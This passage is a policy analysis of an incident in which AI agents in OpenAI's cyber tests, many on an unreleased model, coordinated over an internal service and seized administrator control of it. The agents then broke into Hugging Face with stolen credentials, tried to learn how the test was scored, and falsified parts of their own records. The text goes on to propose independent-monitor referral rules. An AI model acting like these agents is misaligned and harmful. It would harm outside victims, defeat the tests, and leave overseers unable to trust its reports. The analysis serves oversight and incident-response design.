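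*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

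| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
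| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| July 19 | A new alarm leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. |

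The agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement.

OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

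Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's own report that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp its significance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

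### METR's investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, according to Fortune (2026). They agreed on terms on July 29, nine days after OpenAI discovered the link. The terms listed seven questions about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the review period, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

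Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so what they could conclude depended on what OpenAI handed over:

| Visit | Agents' activity records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | A finding that the records covered only a minority of the relevant activity, which OpenAI later put at roughly 30% |
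| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Records covering a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of their own records |

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They could not query the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but acknowledged that they might have missed some. That risk is a serious weakness in an inquiry into deception. Hugging Face had analyzed its own logs with an open model running on its own computers, and a future monitor could do the same at an AI company's offices.

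The terms excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, how well OpenAI had investigated it, and whether its planned fixes would help. They also excluded the agents' activity in May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. The public account of how staff handled the early alarms therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

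OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30. The published version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before both reports came out.

Wijk and colleagues still changed the account of the attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, and Hugging Face also concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because many already believed their tasks had no solution. A monitor that had to stop after its first referral would probably not have corrected the simpler explanation.

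### Two illustrative referrals

The two referrals below are hypothetical and apply FERC's two lists of required items to the real events. They assume that OpenAI had an independent monitor with access to its logs, and that a law required the monitor to send a referral to an AI authority about any unauthorized access to outside systems. The monitor writes on July 20, after OpenAI's contact with Hugging Face.

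**Illustration 1: referral of a suspected violation**

| Item | What the monitor could write | Unknown or unconfirmed on July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | OpenAI, with a contact on its security team | How many agents took part |
| Dates | The weekend of July 11–12 at Hugging Face; agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems on July 19 | When the attack began, and whether related models were still running |
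| Rule | The assumed ban on unauthorized access to outside systems | Whether any existing law applied |
| Acts | Agents left their test environment, used other people's credentials and entered Hugging Face's internal systems | The full sequence, and which other services they had entered |
| Consequences | Intruders reached internal data and credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild servers; no cost estimate yet | Whether the attack affected customers' data |
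| Manipulation | Agents apparently tried to cheat on a test of dangerous abilities, which makes its results unreliable | That agents had falsified some of their own records |
| Other information | The alarms of June 27 and July 5, the decision to continue testing, and the location of the logs | How long agents had been using message boards |

FERC's item on manipulation covers market prices, conditions and rules, so it has to be adapted for AI. Interference with a test or a monitor is a reasonable equivalent, since either kind of interference can hide how dangerous a model is.

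The dates in the referral would have needed correcting later. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13. OpenAI says the compromise began on July 11. Hugging Face's timeline probably starts earlier because it includes preparations on another company's computers. A referral can give an approximate date as long as the monitor is required to update it.

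**Illustration 2: referral of a design flaw**

| Item | What the monitor could write | Unknown or unconfirmed on July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Agents in supposedly separate tests shared one internal service, which they used to exchange messages and get online. Staff could let a test continue after a serious alarm. | Whether training had encouraged this behavior |
| Consequences | The break-in at Hugging Face, and agents' control over parts of OpenAI's own systems | Whether other developers had the same problem |
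| Proposed remedy | Cut high-risk tests off from the service, monitor agents during tests, and pause a test if staff cannot quickly show that an alarm is false | Whether these measures would be enough |
| Other information | OpenAI had already rebuilt the service once, and agents got back online within about two days | How many more weaknesses the service had |

OpenAI has since adopted a rule similar to the proposed pause. It expects its staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot conclusively dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

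The monitor could have sent most of the second referral on July 5. By then, staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, but not that any outsider had been harmed. The takeover was clear evidence of a flaw, even though the monitor might have had no violation to report.

An early referral might not have prevented the attack. Even the EU's two-week deadline for answering an alert would have been too slow, because OpenAI resumed testing after two days. To stop the breach, somebody at OpenAI would have had to keep the tests paused until the authority replied or an independent reviewer had checked the repairs. That would have delayed research, but by much less than the shutdowns that followed the breach.

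OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alarm on June 27 came two weeks before the breach and did not stop the tests, so an earlier alert helps only if staff are required to act on it.

### Where the model strains

The third item in the violation referral is easy to fill in only because the illustration assumes a law that bans the conduct. In reality, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research organization, calls it "far from clear" whether the breach met the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked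 for a stricter law. A monitor that could refer only violations might have been unable to report one of the year's most serious AI incidents. A better duty would apply whenever a specified event occurs, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, and would let the authority decide whether anyone broke the law.

Finding a recipient would also have been difficult. California has a confidential channel for developers' incident reports (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), but the state considered this incident outside the reporting law. The FTC's inquiry into AI developers gave it no duty to answer a referral. The EU's AI Office would not gain its enforcement powers for another 13 days. Law enforcement already had Hugging Face's report, but a criminal investigator looks for a culprit and may have little interest in repairing OpenAI's test environment.

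A referral would not have contained the agents either. KQED notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI knew of its role. OpenAI took its first steps to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm on July 19, and in that time agents gained control of more of its systems. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family.

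The monitor could have the right to demand that a named executive pause a test, at any hour. If the executive refused, the monitor would immediately send the refusal and the reasons to the authority. FERC's argument about mitigation weighs against letting the monitor stop a test itself, because it would later have to evaluate its own decisions.

The monitor would also need permission to warn people. Under an exact copy of FERC's secrecy rules, it could not have told Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it. It also could not have warned JFrog, which had to repair its software behind the internal service, or the owners of other accounts the agents had used. OpenAI was free to contact all of them, but a monitor should not have to depend on the company to warn the company's victims.

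Contact with the victim can also produce evidence. If the monitor had referred the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, the duty to desist would have required it to get the authority's direction before asking Hugging Face about the credentials. The contact with Hugging Face revealed that the two attacks were connected. METR's inquiry would have needed a similar direction ten days later, and no authority could have given one.

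### Three amendments

An emergency notice, a standing direction to investigate and a date for publication would each fix a different part of this problem. None of them would have prevented the breach if the first referral had come on July 20.

The monitor would have to send an emergency notice to the authority and any identifiable victims within, say, 24 hours of finding credible evidence that an agent had entered an outside system. The notice would identify the affected system, explain what the victim should check, and mark which facts were uncertain. The technical explanation could come later.

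This would have helped Hugging Face little, because OpenAI found the link and informed Hugging Face on the same day. It might have helped the owners of other accounts more. OpenAI announced on July 28 that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it was still notifying service owners. The duty should also cover an agent that takes control of the company's own systems. The authority would then have received a notice by July 6, and could have asked what OpenAI had changed before it resumed testing.

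The main drawback is false alarms. On July 20, OpenAI had evidence that its agents might be responsible. If similar evidence is wrong four times out of five, four companies will search their systems for nothing for every one that learns of a real intrusion. Writing notices also takes people away from containing the agents, and every recipient might leak a weakness that hasn't been fixed. These drawbacks are acceptable for break-ins because a victim can act on a warning immediately, for example by changing its passwords. They would be harder to justify for a vague concern about a model's behavior.

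An AI authority could give the monitor a standing direction to keep investigating technical causes after any referral. The monitor could then preserve and analyze logs, rerun tests and study training, while the authority would handle questions about what managers knew and decided.

In this case, independent work could have started on July 20 instead of July 29, and OpenAI would not have chosen the questions. The monitor could also have asked how the behavior arose in training, a question METR's terms excluded. OpenAI's own review found that training had rewarded some forms of cheating and probing systems outside the task. No outsider has checked that explanation or whether OpenAI's remedies address the problem.

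This is the most expensive of the three amendments. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. METR and Redwood used $400,000 of computing in six days on a narrower investigation. OpenAI's staff had to collect data and answer questions while investigating the incident themselves, and official investigators might have asked for the same records again.

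The boundary between technical causes and personal responsibility is also hard to enforce. An investigator might ask an engineer a technical question, such as what the June 27 alarm showed, and the engineer might reply that a manager told the team to ignore it. The monitor should record the answer, end that line of questioning and inform the authority. The authority must be able to withdraw the direction quickly if it suspects a crime.

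The public learned about the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. A law could require the monitor to publish a factual account within 45 days of a referral. For a July 20 referral, the deadline would have been September 3. METR and Redwood published 37 days after July 20, so the deadline would have changed nothing here. It would matter if a company wanted to avoid publicity or drag out negotiations over redactions.

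A fixed deadline makes the report less reliable, and a short one could make it misleading. Two weeks after July 20, the investigators had completed only their first visit. They had seen records covering less than a third of the relevant activity and did not yet know that agents had falsified some of them. A company could also exploit the deadline by handing over data late. OpenAI provided the full message board only late on the last day of the first visit, though nothing suggests that it did so to delay the report.

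The monitor should therefore publish on time, list the data it requested but did not receive, and publish a fuller report when it has the rest. It could withhold details of any weakness that someone could still exploit. The authority could postpone publication to protect an investigation, but only for a fixed period and with written reasons. Without these limits, the company would have good grounds to keep asking for postponements.
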